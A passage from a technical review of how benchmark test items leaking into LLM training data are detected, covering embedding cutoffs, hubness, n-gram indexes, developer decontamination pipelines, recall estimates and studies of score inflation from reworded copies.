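where C(n, k) is the number of such sets. The proof compares the queries for two different sets:

1. Choose a text i that is only in the first set and a text j that is only in the second. The first query scores i at least 2γ above j, and the second scores j at least 2γ above i.
2. The difference between the two queries therefore has an inner product of at least 4γ with the difference between the two texts. Two unit vectors are at most 2 apart, so the queries must be at least 2γ apart.
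3. Balls of radius γ around all the queries don't overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ. Comparing volumes shows that there is room for at most (1 + 1/γ)^d of them.

For a score gap of 0.2 and 10 billion texts, the bound is 809 dimensions for sets of 100 and 7,137 for sets of 1,000. The largest embeddings in common use have about 4,096 dimensions.

To find near-copies, an auditor needs only one query for the copies of each test item, not one for every possible set of 1,000 chunks. If every text belonged to exactly one family of copies, an ideal embedder could give each family its own random direction. With 12 billion families in 1,024 dimensions, the closest two would have a cosine of only about 0.3. The dimensions would therefore be enough to keep the families apart, and the difficulty is in training an embedder to do so. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*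 (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for the problem that Weller and colleagues studied, proving that the best possible embeddings need a dimension that grows only logarithmically with the size of the data.

Weller and colleagues also built a test of very simple queries, such as "who likes apples", and leading embedders did badly on it. Later work attributes most of this poor performance to training. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (2026) reports that embedders often do far worse on realistic benchmarks than the positions of the document vectors would allow. It also proves that a broad class of learning algorithms can fail to find a good query encoder even when one exists.

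Some kinds of matching need more than one vector per text. In *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) consider queries with m conditions, each of which a text can meet in several ways. They construct cases where a single vector needs a number of dimensions exponential in m, while a set of vectors for each text needs a total size of order m⁶. To score a text, the multi-vector method finds the best match for each query vector among the text's vectors and averages the results. On a shopping benchmark with 50,000 products, multi-vector models did about twice as well as single-vector models, even after both had trained on the task.

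Recognising a copied maths problem is somewhat similar, because the numbers, the inequality and the question all have to match. But these models usually store a vector for every token. In the previous section's example that would mean 6 trillion vectors instead of 12 billion, so the method is more practical for checking a shortlist.

### Hubs and crowded regions

A given cosine also doesn't mean the same thing everywhere in an embedding space, which is a problem for a single cutoff. One reason is hubness, where a few points appear among the nearest neighbours of very many others. If we list the five nearest neighbours of every point in a collection, each point appears in five lists on average. *GICDM* (2026) measured several sets of image embeddings and found that even in the mildest case, the most frequently listed 1% of points appeared more than four times as often as average, while 10%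 of points appeared in no list.

Language-model embeddings tend to crowd into a narrow cone, as *With Argus Eyes* (2026) describes, and this crowding easily produces hubs, which are texts close to many unrelated texts. Suppose a typical vector has a cosine of 0.6 to the centre of the cone and is otherwise random. Two unrelated texts then have a cosine of about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, while a text with a cosine of 0.8 to the centre has a cosine of about 0.48 to every typical text. In 1,024 dimensions the random part changes these values by only about 0.02, so this text is closer to almost every query than nearly all other unrelated texts are. In a search for test items, the same generic passage could appear as a match for hundreds of unrelated questions.

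Density causes a similar problem, since common subjects fill some regions with far more texts than others. Suppose the dictionary task has thousands of unrelated programming exercises with cosines above 0.8, while the closest unrelated text to the AIME question has a cosine of 0.55. A cutoff of 0.8 then returns thousands of false matches for the dictionary task and misses a disguised copy of the AIME question at 0.7, even though that copy is much closer to the question than any unrelated text is. *The Crowded Embedding Space* (2026) describes how density also makes popular topics dominate lists of neighbours and push rarer ones out.

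*Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) lists eleven corrections. One of them, local scaling, measures the distance between two points relative to how far each is from its own neighbours. This would make the copy at 0.7 look closer than the exercises at 0.8. It can't help with the reversed inequality, where the copy and the near-miss are in the same neighbourhood.

### An audit of sixteen maths corpora

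*What Should We Remove?* (Xin, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on cutoffs. It audits sixteen open collections of maths problems that developers use for reinforcement learning in which a program checks the model's answers. The collections contain 1,673,514 items, some of which appear in more than one collection. Xin compared them with 1,949 questions from six benchmarks: MATH-500, GSM8K, AMC23 and three years of the AIME.

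An existing pipeline produced 21,796 candidate pairs of a training item and a benchmark question, which either had enough words in common or had a cosine similarity of at least 0.80 under a small embedder. Two reviewers independently labelled 594 of the pairs without seeing the scores, the source or each other's labels. They agreed on 89%, and a third pass settled the rest. A pair counted as contamination if the two problems were the same, even if worded differently, or if the training item revealed the benchmark question's solution. Pairs that shared a template but had different numbers and different answers did not count.

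Xin used these labels to test eight rules for removing training items. The exact rule matches pairs whose text is the same apart from formatting, and the lexical rule adds pairs with many shared 13-grams or a high estimated Jaccard similarity. Five rules add to the lexical matches every pair whose cosine similarity is above a cutoff. The last rule relies mainly on an LLM judge's comparison of the two problems, and uses fixed rules for pairs the judge didn't compare.

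The 146 held-out pairs in the table come from three corpora and from benchmark questions, all of which Xin kept out of the calibration set. The last column comes from a separate sample of 80 training items, for which reviewers checked every candidate match. A removal counted as wrong if none of the item's matches was contamination.

| Rule | Precision, held-out | Recall, held-out | Items removed from all corpora | Wrong removals in the sample |
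|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1.00 | 0.07 | 82 | None removed |
| Lexical | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1,021 | 1 of 4 |
| Cosine ≥ 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1,106 | 1 of 4 |
| Cosine ≥ 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 1,491 | 1 of 5 |
| Cosine ≥ 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 2,720 | 3 of 7 |
| Cosine ≥ 0.85 | 0.28 | 0.97 | 7,701 | 19 of 25 |
| Cosine ≥ 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.99 | 16,067 | 52 of 59 |
| LLM judge | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1,314 | 0 of 6 |

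No cosine cutoff came close to the judge on both measures. Before seeing any labels, Xin had decided to choose the lowest cutoff with a precision of at least 0.90 on the 448 calibration pairs, counting uncertain pairs as errors. The best cutoff reached only 0.21. The judge's rule also missed the target on the calibration pairs, with a precision of 0.81, but it reached 0.94 on the held-out pairs.

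Each cosine rule includes the lexical rule's mistakes, which makes it hard to see how informative the cosine itself is. For each band of cosines, we can subtract Xin's weighted totals for one rule from those for the next to find what share of the pairs added to the lexical matches are real contamination.

| Cosine | Calibration | Held-out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and above | 33% | 97% |
| 0.90 to 0.95 | 23% | 46% |
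| 0.85 to 0.90 | 5% | 4% |
| 0.80 to 0.85 | 1% | 1% |

Below a cosine similarity of 0.90, almost all matches are false in both sets of corpora. Above 0.95, with the same embedder, about a third of the matches were true in one set and nearly all were true in the other. These percentages come from few pairs, but they suggest that each corpus needs its own check, such as the one Spiesberger and colleagues made by cosine band for Olmo 3.

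Whether a removal is wrong also depends on the definition of contamination. Spiesberger and colleagues use a functional definition that can count a problem with changed numbers as a duplicate, so some of the 52 wrong removals might be right under that definition. How much mistakes matter also depends on the purpose. Even the 0.80 rule removes less than 1% of the training items, which a developer may accept, but an auditor who reported all 16,067 as contaminated would probably overstate the problem many times over.

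The recall figures cover only the candidates that the pipeline retrieved. A disguised copy with a cosine of 0.75 and few shared words never became a candidate, so no rule could find it, and missing it did not lower any rule's recall. The 0.80 rule has a recall of almost 1 because 0.80 was also the cutoff for retrieving candidates by cosine. If the pipeline had retrieved only half of the real copies in the corpora, the judge's detection recall over all of them would be about 0.49.

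The samples are also small. None of the six removals was a confirmed mistake, though one is unresolved, and this result is compatible with a true error rate of nearly 40%. All the problems were maths in English, where templates with changed numbers are common.

### Nearest neighbours in a growing corpus

Xin's collections hold fewer than two million problems, and web corpora are thousands of times larger. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) measured how corpus size changes the distance to the nearest neighbour. They embedded all 192 million documents of FineWeb-Edu-Dedup, a deduplicated collection of educational web pages. They then drew samples of between 10,000 and 100 million documents and calculated each document's highest cosine similarity to any other in the sample.

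As a corpus grows, a text's nearest neighbour gets closer even if the two texts are unrelated. If N points are spread evenly in d dimensions, the number within a small distance r of a given point is proportional to N·r^d. The nearest neighbour is roughly at the distance where this number reaches 1, so its distance shrinks as N^(−1/d). For unit-length embeddings, 1 minus the cosine is half the squared distance, so it shrinks as N^(−2/d).

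With d = 36 as before, having ten times as many texts reduces the gap by only 12%, but the reductions compound. If the average gap is 0.30 among 10,000 texts, it is 0.18 among 100 million, so the average cosine to the nearest neighbour rises from 0.70 to 0.82. A typical text would then have a neighbour above a cutoff of 0.80 without any copying.

The real documents followed a power law of this kind up to about a million documents. Beyond about 10 million, the gap shrank much faster than the law predicts. In a corpus of 44 million synthetic documents, the faster shrinking began at about a tenth of that size.

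A model that Kazdan and colleagues use elsewhere in the study may explain this. It separates documents whose nearest neighbour has the same meaning from those whose nearest neighbour has a different meaning. If a corpus has K equally common meanings, the chance that a document shares its meaning with another in a sample of N is about 1 − exp(−N/K). For K = 100 million, that is 1% in a sample of 1 million, 10% in 10 million and 63% in 100 million. As the sample grows, the nearest document with a different meaning gets closer slowly, while documents with the same meaning are almost absent at first and then appear quickly.

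The extra neighbours could therefore be real semantic duplicates that MinHash missed, or pages on crowded topics that the embedder can't separate. The cosines alone aren't enough to tell which, and Kazdan and colleagues acknowledge that their embedder doesn't spread texts evenly through the space.

A fixed radius returns more matches as the corpus grows, and faster growth worsens this problem. Suppose an auditor tests a cutoff on 1% of a corpus and finds that only 1% of clean test items match an unrelated chunk. The full corpus gives each item 100 times as many chances of a false match. If these chances are independent, about 63% of clean items will have one. A leaked question may have just one copy in the whole corpus, which the sample would miss 99% of the time. The auditor could easily conclude from the sample that the cutoff produces few false alarms, and have no real copies to test it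 on.

### Setting the cutoff from the corpus itself

One remedy is to measure how close neighbours normally are in the full corpus. Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026) did this for images in *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision–Language Benchmarks*, using two embedders to search 1.85 million figures from medical papers for near-copies of benchmark images. To set each embedder's cutoff, they took 5,000 figures, found each one's nearest neighbour among the rest, and chose the distance so that only 1% of these neighbours were closer. The cutoffs corresponded to cosines of 0.982 and 0.985, far stricter than those in Xin's audit.

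This method adjusts to the embedder and the size of the corpus, but it assumes that exact duplicates make up no more than 1% of the corpus. Above that, the cutoff distance falls to zero and the search finds only identical images. Someone using the method on web text would have to remove exact duplicates first. Cutoffs this strict also leave little room for numerical differences. Rashid and Kellis embedded the same 500 texts with two hosted copies of one text model and got an average cosine of 0.9947 between the paired vectors, instead of 1.

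The first embedder flagged 19.8% of the images in the SLAKE-En benchmark, and the second flagged 4.2%. For VQA-RAD, another set of medical images, the rates were 4.9% and 0.9%. As a check, Xu and colleagues ran the same search on 2,000 paintings and got no flags. SLAKE-En therefore seemed to have unusually many close matches, although how many more it had depended heavily on the embedder.

Xu and colleagues looked at all 20 distinct images that either embedder flagged. At most one was a possible duplicate. The other 19 showed the same type of scan and view as the images they matched, such as a frontal chest X-ray, but came from different patients. Some figures were the nearest neighbour of more than one benchmark image, as hubs would be.

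The cutoff was based on how close neighbours were across the whole corpus, and standard X-ray views probably resemble one another much more than medical figures in general do. Comparing chest X-rays only with other chest X-rays would have given a fairer cutoff. This resemblance may not explain all the flags, though, since VQA-RAD also consists of medical scans and had far fewer. Xu and colleagues conclude that SLAKE-En's images come from sources similar to those of the published figures.

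They also checked whether the flagged images gave models an advantage. For four vision-language models, they compared the probability of the correct answer on the 247 questions about flagged images with the probability on the other 814. The differences were small and went in both directions, and a model with no known training on medical questions showed a difference of similar size.

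## How do model developers screen training data, and how do they know what they missed?

Developers who screen trillions of tokens mostly look for shared words, because embedding that much text takes far more computation. They use embeddings and LLM judges mainly on fine-tuning data, the much smaller datasets used late in training to teach a model to follow instructions and solve particular kinds of problems. Estimating what a screen missed requires separate tests, and few developers publish any.

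### An index of the benchmark

An inverted index lists, for each n-gram, the test items that contain it, much as a book's index lists the pages for each word. *Olmo 3* describes a tool called decon that works as follows:

1. Split each test item into a question, an answer and, for some benchmarks, a passage that the question is about. Hash the question's n-grams, which have five tokens by default, and record which items contain each one.
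2. Go through a training document and look up an n-gram every few tokens. Almost none of them are in the index, so this is fast.
3. After a hit, move left and right one token at a time and note which items keep matching. Drop an item once it has 11 misses.
4. Score each remaining item by the share of its question's n-grams that turned up, giving rare n-grams more weight.
5. If that score is high enough, look for the answer and the passage nearby and include them in the score.

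Changing one token breaks up to five n-grams, so the allowance of 11 misses lets the search continue past a small edit. Some n-grams are so common that a hit on them means little, so decon doesn't start a search from them.

The weighted score for a question is

O = (sum of idf over the n-grams found) / (sum of idf over all the question's n-grams).

Here idf is the inverse document frequency, usually the logarithm of the number of items divided by the number that contain the n-gram. "Write a function to sort a dictionary by value" has five 5-grams if each word is a token. Suppose 30 of MBPP's 974 tasks contain "write a function to sort", 25 contain "a function to sort a", two contain each of the next two 5-grams, and only this task contains the last. The weights are then 3.5, 3.7, 6.2, 6.2 and 6.9. A page that says "Write a function to sort a list" shares two of the five 5-grams, but its weighted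 score is only 0.27. "Write a function to sort a dictionary by key" shares four and scores 0.74, although it's a different task. The light edit "Write a Python function that sorts a dictionary by value" shares none, so decon misses it.

For an item with a question and an answer, the question normally supplies 75% of the total score and the answer 25%. A short question counts for less, so one with five n-grams supplies about 47% and the answer supplies the rest. *Olmo 3* also states that short texts need stronger matches, but one of the printed formulas has the opposite effect, because it multiplies the scores of long texts by 0.8 and leaves those of short texts unchanged. The name of the setting, "perfect match decay", suggests that the reduction is meant to apply to the required score instead. A text of up to 20 tokens would then need a perfect match, and one of 50 tokens or more would need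 a score of 80%.

The Olmo developers used decon on the model's midtraining data, about 100 billion tokens of selected text that follow the main pretraining mix.

*Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes an index of the corpus rather than the benchmark. The index stores the text in a compressed form that lets a program count every occurrence of a string, locate each one and recover the words around it. Building this index takes more work than indexing a benchmark, but anyone with a new benchmark can then search the corpus without scanning it again. The search finds only exact matches, so, like decon, it misses reworded copies.

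### What K2-Horizon removed

*K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) presents six open models released in November 2026, four of them pretrained on 22 trillion tokens. The developers modified decon to use 8-grams and remove every document with a score of at least 0.85. They scanned every data source against 208 benchmarks. The datasets they discuss are all pretraining data, although some consist of exercises in the style of fine-tuning data.

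They removed 88,625 documents with a total of 197,149 matches, counting each pairing of a document with a test item as one match. Removal was still unfinished for two more datasets, which had another 12,616 matches. MMLU and MMLU-Pro, two large multiple-choice tests, account for about 85% of the 197,149. MBPP+, an extended version of MBPP, had 137 matches in 24 documents. Even in the dataset with the highest share of matching documents, only 0.026% had a match.

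The removals cover only the 18 benchmarks on which the developers report results. This protects the published scores from verbatim copies, but someone who tests the models on another of the 208 benchmarks can't assume that the training data contains no copies of it.

*K2-Horizon* says that the scan won't find paraphrased or translated items. It may also miss some much closer copies. The scores below assume that all n-grams have equal weight and that the developers kept decon's 75:25 split between question and answer. If a page changes one token in the middle of a 30-token question, eight of the question's 23 8-grams no longer match. Even if the page copies the answer in full, it scores 0.75 × 15/23 + 0.25 = 0.74 and stays in the corpus. With decon's usual 5-grams, it would score 0.86 and be removed. A page that copies the question exactly but leaves out the answer scores 0.75 with either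 n-gram length, so it also stays.

About 172,000 of the 197,149 matches have published scores of at least 0.95, and the developers describe most of what they removed as near-exact copies. This could be because edited copies are rare or because few of them score 0.85 or higher.

### Embeddings for fine-tuning data

The developers of *IronLLM*, a small model for robots and other devices, searched its pretraining corpus of 6.2 trillion tokens with a weighted 5-gram index much like decon's. For the several million fine-tuning conversations, they instead compared the embedding of each instruction with that of each benchmark question. Pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.8 went to an LLM judge and then to a human reader.

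The difference in compute probably explains the choice. At the rate in the earlier example, embedding five million conversations of 1,000 tokens each would take about 30 GPU-hours, compared with about 36,000 for the pretraining corpus. But as a result, a paraphrase in the pretraining text goes unnoticed.

*IronLLM* reports scores recalculated after removing contaminated items from the tests, but it doesn't describe removing any training text. The score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 78.6 to 76.9, while the score on MBPP rose from 45.0 to 47.3, perhaps because the removed MBPP tasks were harder than average. The remaining items may include some whose only copies in the pretraining data are paraphrases, so the comparison gives little information about those items.

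The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) describes screening fine-tuning data for a computer-security model by exact matching, 8-grams and embeddings, with an LLM to check the embedding matches. The developers kept only candidate matches with a cosine similarity between 0.75 and 0.95, reasoning that exact matching had already caught anything closer. That assumption is risky because, in Xin's audit of maths corpora, the pairs above 0.95 that word matching had missed included many real copies. In the security model's screening, only the 8-gram check could catch a lightly edited question with a similarity of 0.96, and it flags a sample only if more than half of the sample's tokens match.

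### The Nemotron 3.5 pipeline

NVIDIA describes the most detailed of these screens in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), published in October. It covers the data for supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates example answers, and for reinforcement learning, where it earns rewards for good ones. The benchmark side has 30 benchmarks with about 30,000 questions. Each training sample goes through four steps:

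1. **Normalisation.** The program keeps only the user's request or the problem statement and strips out template text that recurs across the dataset.
2. **Retrieval.** It compares the sample with every benchmark question in two ways. One is the share of the question's 8-grams and 13-grams that appear in the sample. The other is the highest cosine between any chunk of the sample and any chunk of the question. The chunks are 512 bytes long, or about 128 tokens, and overlap by half.
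3. **Verification.** An LLM judge, Claude Opus 4.6, reads each shortlisted pair. It labels the pair as a direct copy, a paraphrase, answer leakage, method leakage, a mere overlap of style, or no contamination, and rates the severity from 0 to 4.
4. **Removal.** The program deletes the sample if any of its pairs has one of the four contaminating labels and a severity of at least 3.

The short chunks keep a copied question from being lost in a long prompt. A pair goes to the judge only if its cosine similarity is at least 0.75 or its n-gram overlap is at least 0.5. It must also be among the question's 20 candidates with the highest combined score or the top two on either measure.

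The screen removed 14,793 fine-tuning samples and 5,878 reinforcement-learning samples, a total of 20,671, or about 0.09% of the data. These samples matched 1,808 questions (6.0%) in 22 of the 30 benchmarks, including a quarter of the problems in MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems. These percentages imply about 23 million samples and nearly 700 billion possible sample-question pairs. The judge found severe contamination in about 3% of the pairs it read, so it must have read roughly 700,000 or more, about one possible pair in a million.

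Any search for shared words would have missed some of the removed samples. These include MATH-500 problems in Chinese, some of which ask for the sum of the numerator and denominator of the original answer. Other such samples are maths problems in which the answer to a benchmark question appears as an intermediate step.

The judge's "method leakage" label covers problems that differ from the test item only in surface details or numbers. Xin's audit and *IronLLM* use narrower definitions, so their counts aren't directly comparable with NVIDIA's.

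Because the screen searches for a fixed number of neighbours, it can miss copies of items that appear many times. At most 24 samples per question can reach the judge, so if a puzzle has 100 copies, at least 76 stay in the training data. The program processes the data in shards, so it misses fewer copies if the limit applies to each shard separately.

### A test with planted variants

NVIDIA also tested the screen on contamination it had created. The developers applied 13 kinds of alteration, most at four strengths, to every question in Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions). Some alterations only added typing errors or cut off part of the text. For others, a language model paraphrased the question, translated it or restated it more abstractly. The developers mixed the resulting 14,063 variants with 12,763 distractors, which were unaltered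 questions from other benchmarks in the same fields.

The judge identified 87.5% of the Terminal-Bench variants and 79.1% of the GPQA variants, and wrongly flagged one distractor. A cosine cutoff of 0.85 found 61.2% and 47.4%, respectively.

These percentages measure the judge alone. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* reports them in a comparison of each signal used by itself, and the test can't have used the normal 24-place shortlist. The totals work out to 49 variants per question, so fewer than half could have reached the judge through that shortlist, yet the judge found 87.5%. The test therefore doesn't show how often a copy hidden among 23 million real samples would reach the judge. NVIDIA acknowledges that candidate selection limits the recall of the whole screen.

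Recall also depends on how a copy differs from the original. The table gives the share of variants that at least one of the three signals (n-grams, embeddings or the judge) linked to the right question.

| Alteration | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| None (verbatim copy) | 100% | 100% |
| Paraphrase | 97.2% | 93.2% |
| Translation | 94.7% | 79.4% |
| More abstract restatement | 73.6% | 65.0% |
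| Random words left out | 67.1% | 55.3% |

The figures at the bottom are low partly because the strongest alterations still count as copies, even though they often leave too little to identify the question. The figures for translations may overstate how well the full pipeline would do. NVIDIA found that the judge alone recovered almost all the translations, but in normal use a translation has to pass one of the other two signals to reach the judge.

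The single false alarm suggests high precision. At the same rate, 700,000 judged pairs would produce about 55 false alarms, compared with over 20,000 removals. But real candidates are probably harder to reject than questions from another benchmark, because they were shortlisted for their resemblance to a particular question.

### Detection recall as a product

To be found by an embedding search, a copy has to pass every stage. Its detection recall is therefore a product of conditional rates:

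detection recall = P(within the cutoff) × P(returned by the index, given that it is within the cutoff) × P(accepted by the judge, given that it was returned).

If the three stages keep 95%, 90% and 85% of the real copies that reach them, together they keep only 73%. Of 1,000 real copies, 50 would lie outside the cutoff, the index would miss 95, and the judge would reject 128, leaving 727.

With these numbers, a perfect judge would raise the total to 0.86 and a perfect index would raise it to 0.81. If only half the copies lay within the cutoff, which could happen if they were heavily reworded, the total would be 0.38. A perfect judge would then raise it only to 0.45.

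Each stage's rate has to be measured on the copies that reach that stage. An index's usual recall figure covers all near vectors, most of which may not be copies. Similarly, Nemotron's 87.5% covers all the Terminal-Bench variants, including many that retrieval would have missed. The judge might do better on the variants that retrieval finds, because they tend to be closer to the original.

The stages also vary between screens. Nemotron's program compares every sample with every question, so no index can miss a pair, but a copy must still rank among the 24 candidates to be found. The program examines only problem statements, so it cannot find a test question quoted in a model-written answer.

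### Three ways to estimate what is missing

A developer could estimate the recall of the whole screening pipeline by planting altered copies of test items in the real training data before screening, counting how many the screen removes, and noting which stage missed the others. If the screen removed 146 of 200 copies of one kind, its recall for that kind would be 73%, give or take about six points. Each question should have few enough planted copies that they don't push one another off the shortlist. The main weakness is that nobody knows what mixture of paraphrases, translations and excerpts the real contamination contains, so separate results for each kind are more informative than a single average.

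Brute-force checks on a sample of test items can help developers tune an index, but they measure only what the index misses within the cutoff, not copies beyond it. Reading random samples of the unflagged data won't help much with those copies because they're so rare. If 1,000 copies remained among 23 million samples, a reader who checked 1,000 samples at random would have about a 4% chance of finding one or more. Reading pairs just beyond the cutoff is more productive, but it won't reveal copies much farther away.

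A third approach uses two detectors, much as ecologists estimate an animal population by catching and recatching animals. Suppose an n-gram search finds 300 real copies, an embedding search finds 500, and 200 are in both sets. The embedding search found two thirds of the copies that the n-gram search found. If the two searches are independent, it also found about two thirds of all the copies, so there are about 750 in total. Together the searches found 600, so both missed about 150.

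Text searches are rarely independent, however, because they all find verbatim copies easily and struggle with disguised ones. For example, a dataset might contain 200 lightly edited copies and 800 disguised ones. An n-gram search and an embedding search each find 95% of the lightly edited copies, but the n-gram search finds only 5% of the disguised copies and the embedding search 40%. The n-gram search then finds 230 copies, the embedding search finds 510, and about 197 are in both sets. The same calculation puts the total at about 600 instead of 1,000. Together the searches found about 543 copies, so the developer would think they had found 91% of the copies when they had found only 54%.

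A text search would be better paired with a detector that works differently. NVIDIA also uses CoDeC, which probes a trained model for traces of a benchmark instead of searching its training text. A translation that both text searches miss might still leave such a trace. But CoDeC doesn't produce a list of copies, so it can't supply the overlap that the calculation needs.

### What "no matches" proves

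*K2-Horizon* reports no matches for GPQA Diamond or the 2025 AIME. If the scan was complete, no document it examined scored 0.85 or more against any of those questions. Reworded versions could still be present, and about 10 trillion of the pretraining tokens are synthetic text, in which language models may well have reworded problems. Anthropic's filters missed rephrased AIME questions in the training data for Claude Opus 4.5.

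Eight of Nemotron's 30 benchmarks, mostly recent ones, had no matches either. The limit of 24 candidates matters less here than for counting copies, since a single close copy would probably be among the 24. Finding no matches is also stronger evidence against paraphrases than an n-gram scan could provide. But the search would still miss a copy that failed the retrieval thresholds or that the judge didn't rate as severe.

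A negative result is stronger evidence that an item is uncontaminated when the screen's detection recall is higher. Suppose 100 of a benchmark's 1,000 items have one copy each in the training data. With a recall of 0.73 and no false alarms, 73 items produce a match. Of the 927 that don't, 27 have a copy, so the chance that an unmatched item is contaminated falls from 10% to about 3%. With a recall of 0.38, it falls only to about 6%. If all the copies are translations that the screen can't detect, the chance stays at 10%. Having several copies of an item makes detection more likely only if the copies differ, because a screen that misses a translation will also miss identical copies of it.

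Test items can also influence training without being copied into the data, and a search for copies can't detect this. *IndustryLLM* (2026) describes a model for industrial purchasing whose developers used n-grams to filter its training data against 14 benchmarks, including IndustryBench, a test in the model's own field. They had also used the model's errors on IndustryBench to decide how to improve the training data. For that reason, and because n-gram filtering can't remove every paraphrase, they treat IndustryBench as a development tool rather than a blind test.

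## What have embedding searches found, and do near-copies raise scores?

A reworded test item in the training data distorts a score only if training on it helps the model answer the original. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) measured how large this effect can be in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*. They had a language model reword every item of a benchmark, rewording an item again if a search for shared words still matched it to the original. They then fine-tuned models on the reworded items and tested those models on the originals. One of the benchmarks was HumanEval, a set of 164 Python tasks.

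| Benchmark | Model | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Llama 2 13B | 54.8 | 85.9 |
| GSM8K | Llama 2 13B | 28.7 | 95.3 |
| HumanEval | CodeLlama 13B | 36.0 | 81.1 |

GPT-4 scored 67.0 on HumanEval at the time. In separate detection tests on MMLU and HumanEval, a search for shared 10-grams found none of the reworded items. Training on HumanEval solutions translated into C still raised the 13B model's score to 48.2.

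These runs show how much scores can rise, but not the typical increase. The MMLU models were trained on the reworded test 16 times, which is much more exposure than a few stray copies in a web corpus would give.

Yang and colleagues also searched real training data, using embeddings to retrieve candidates and GPT-4 to judge them. They found reworded versions of 31 HumanEval tasks (18.9%) in a 4 GB subset of The Stack, a public collection of code. They also found versions of 21 tasks in CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 exercises written by an OpenAI model, even though GPT-4 checked only the exercise closest to each task. They left open whether a maths problem with changed numbers should count.

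### The search through Olmo 3's training data

Spiesberger and colleagues searched far more text, about 350 million passages. These came from a 1% sample of Olmo 3's pretraining data and all of its post-training data, which consists of example answers, pairs of better and worse answers, and problems for reinforcement learning. For each benchmark item, they took the 0.1% of passages in each of five datasets with the highest cosine similarity to the item. For the two programming benchmarks, an LLM judge then read 100 of these per dataset, either the closest 100 or a random 100. A stronger model rechecked the pairs the first judge accepted.

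| Benchmark | Contents | What the search found |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 257 short Python tasks (a checked version of the test set) | Semantic duplicates of every task |
| CodeForces | 468 competitive-programming problems | Semantic duplicates of 75.9% of the problems |
| ZebraLogic | 1,000 logic-grid puzzles | Exact duplicates of at least 49.5% of the puzzles, and a few semantic duplicates |
| MuSR | 250 murder mysteries to solve | No duplicates |

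The ZebraLogic copies were in the reinforcement-learning data, and the Olmo developers have since fixed the error. Olmo 3's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during reinforcement learning, and Spiesberger and colleagues think the copies are the likely cause. The copies may not explain all of the rise, since the previous training stage raised the score from 18% to 28.4% and the researchers found no duplicates in that stage's data.

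Fewer than 1% of the pairs with a cosine similarity below 0.35 were duplicates. The share rose steeply between 0.4 and 0.7, and reached 60% to 85% above 0.8. Xin's audit used a different embedder and a much narrower definition of a match, and almost all its pairs between 0.80 and 0.85 were false matches.

Spiesberger and colleagues then ran published decontamination methods on the confirmed pairs. No single method removed more than 6.5% of them, and all the methods together removed 10.9% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.6% of the MBPP pairs. These figures slightly understate how well the methods work, because the Olmo developers had already screened some of the data for shared words, which would have removed some of the easiest cases.

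### How far to trust the counts

Spiesberger and colleagues checked the first judge against 190 pairs they had labelled by hand. The judge accepted at least 96% of the pairs they considered exact or equivalent. It missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs and 16.5% of the MBPP pairs in which the training problem was a more general version of the test problem. It wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the non-duplicates in any category.

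Spiesberger and colleagues conclude that their figures are lower bounds. This conclusion is reasonable for the number of duplicate pairs but less certain for the share of test items with at least one duplicate, because each item has many chances of a false match. With 100 candidates and a judge that wrongly accepts 5% of non-duplicates, an item with no duplicates would almost certainly get at least one false match.

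The MBPP result doesn't depend on such errors, because about 90% of the tasks had a duplicate as their closest match. For CodeForces, the share rose from 28.4% with only the closest match to about 76% with the closest 100. False matches could account for part of that rise, although the second judge should have removed many of them.

### A leaked item or an ordinary exercise?

Training data can match a benchmark task without anyone having copied the benchmark. One MBPP task is to check whether two lists have an element in common, and its match in the training data is to list the common elements. Any programming course might include either exercise.

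The definition is also broad. Spiesberger and colleagues had a language model sort 2,350 confirmed pairs by how the training text related to the test item.

| Relation to the test item | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly verbatim | 15.3% | 2.2% |
| Paraphrase in the same language | 9.9% | 19.3% |
| Translation into another human or programming language | 1.9% | 8.9% |
| Complementary problem | 1.6% | 4.1% |
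| More general problem | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| Different problem, same algorithm | 63.2% | 42.9% |

A narrower definition, such as the one in *IronLLM*, would probably keep only the first three rows, which make up 27% of the CodeForces pairs and 30% of the MBPP pairs. That leaves about 312 of the 1,150 CodeForces pairs, which could cover at most two thirds of the 468 problems, or fewer if some problems have more than one pair.

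Spiesberger and colleagues can reply that their definition is functional. If learning to solve a training exercise is enough to solve the test item, then a correct answer to that item is poor evidence that the model can handle unfamiliar problems, whether someone copied the exercise from MBPP or invented it independently.

I find this reply convincing if we read the score as a measure of generalisation. It matters less to a customer who wants a model to write common Python functions, because such a model needs practice on them. Similarly, Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge that developers may aim to include all common tasks in training.

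To test how much of the MBPP result is due to ordinary practice material, someone could write a few hundred beginners' exercises after the corpus was complete and search for them in the same way. If nearly all of them had matches too, the 100% figure for MBPP would mostly reflect how common such exercises are.

These rates also can't be compared with the 6% of benchmark questions that NVIDIA matched in the Nemotron 3.5 data, so the gap between 6% and 100% doesn't show that NVIDIA's data is cleaner. NVIDIA checked different benchmarks, searched no pretraining data, sent far fewer candidates to its judge, and didn't count a shared algorithm on its own as a match.

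### Fine-tuning on duplicates

To measure the effect on scores, Spiesberger and colleagues split each of three benchmarks in half. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half (the seen items), then tested it on the original items of both halves. They created the semantic duplicates themselves, and Claude Opus 4.5 wrote worked solutions for the model to imitate. They used a related benchmark as a control to check whether any gain carried over to other problems in the same field.

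The table gives accuracy in per cent, with ranges where there were several versions of the training data. The close non-duplicates are the passages in the Olmo data that had the highest cosine similarity to the benchmark without being duplicates.

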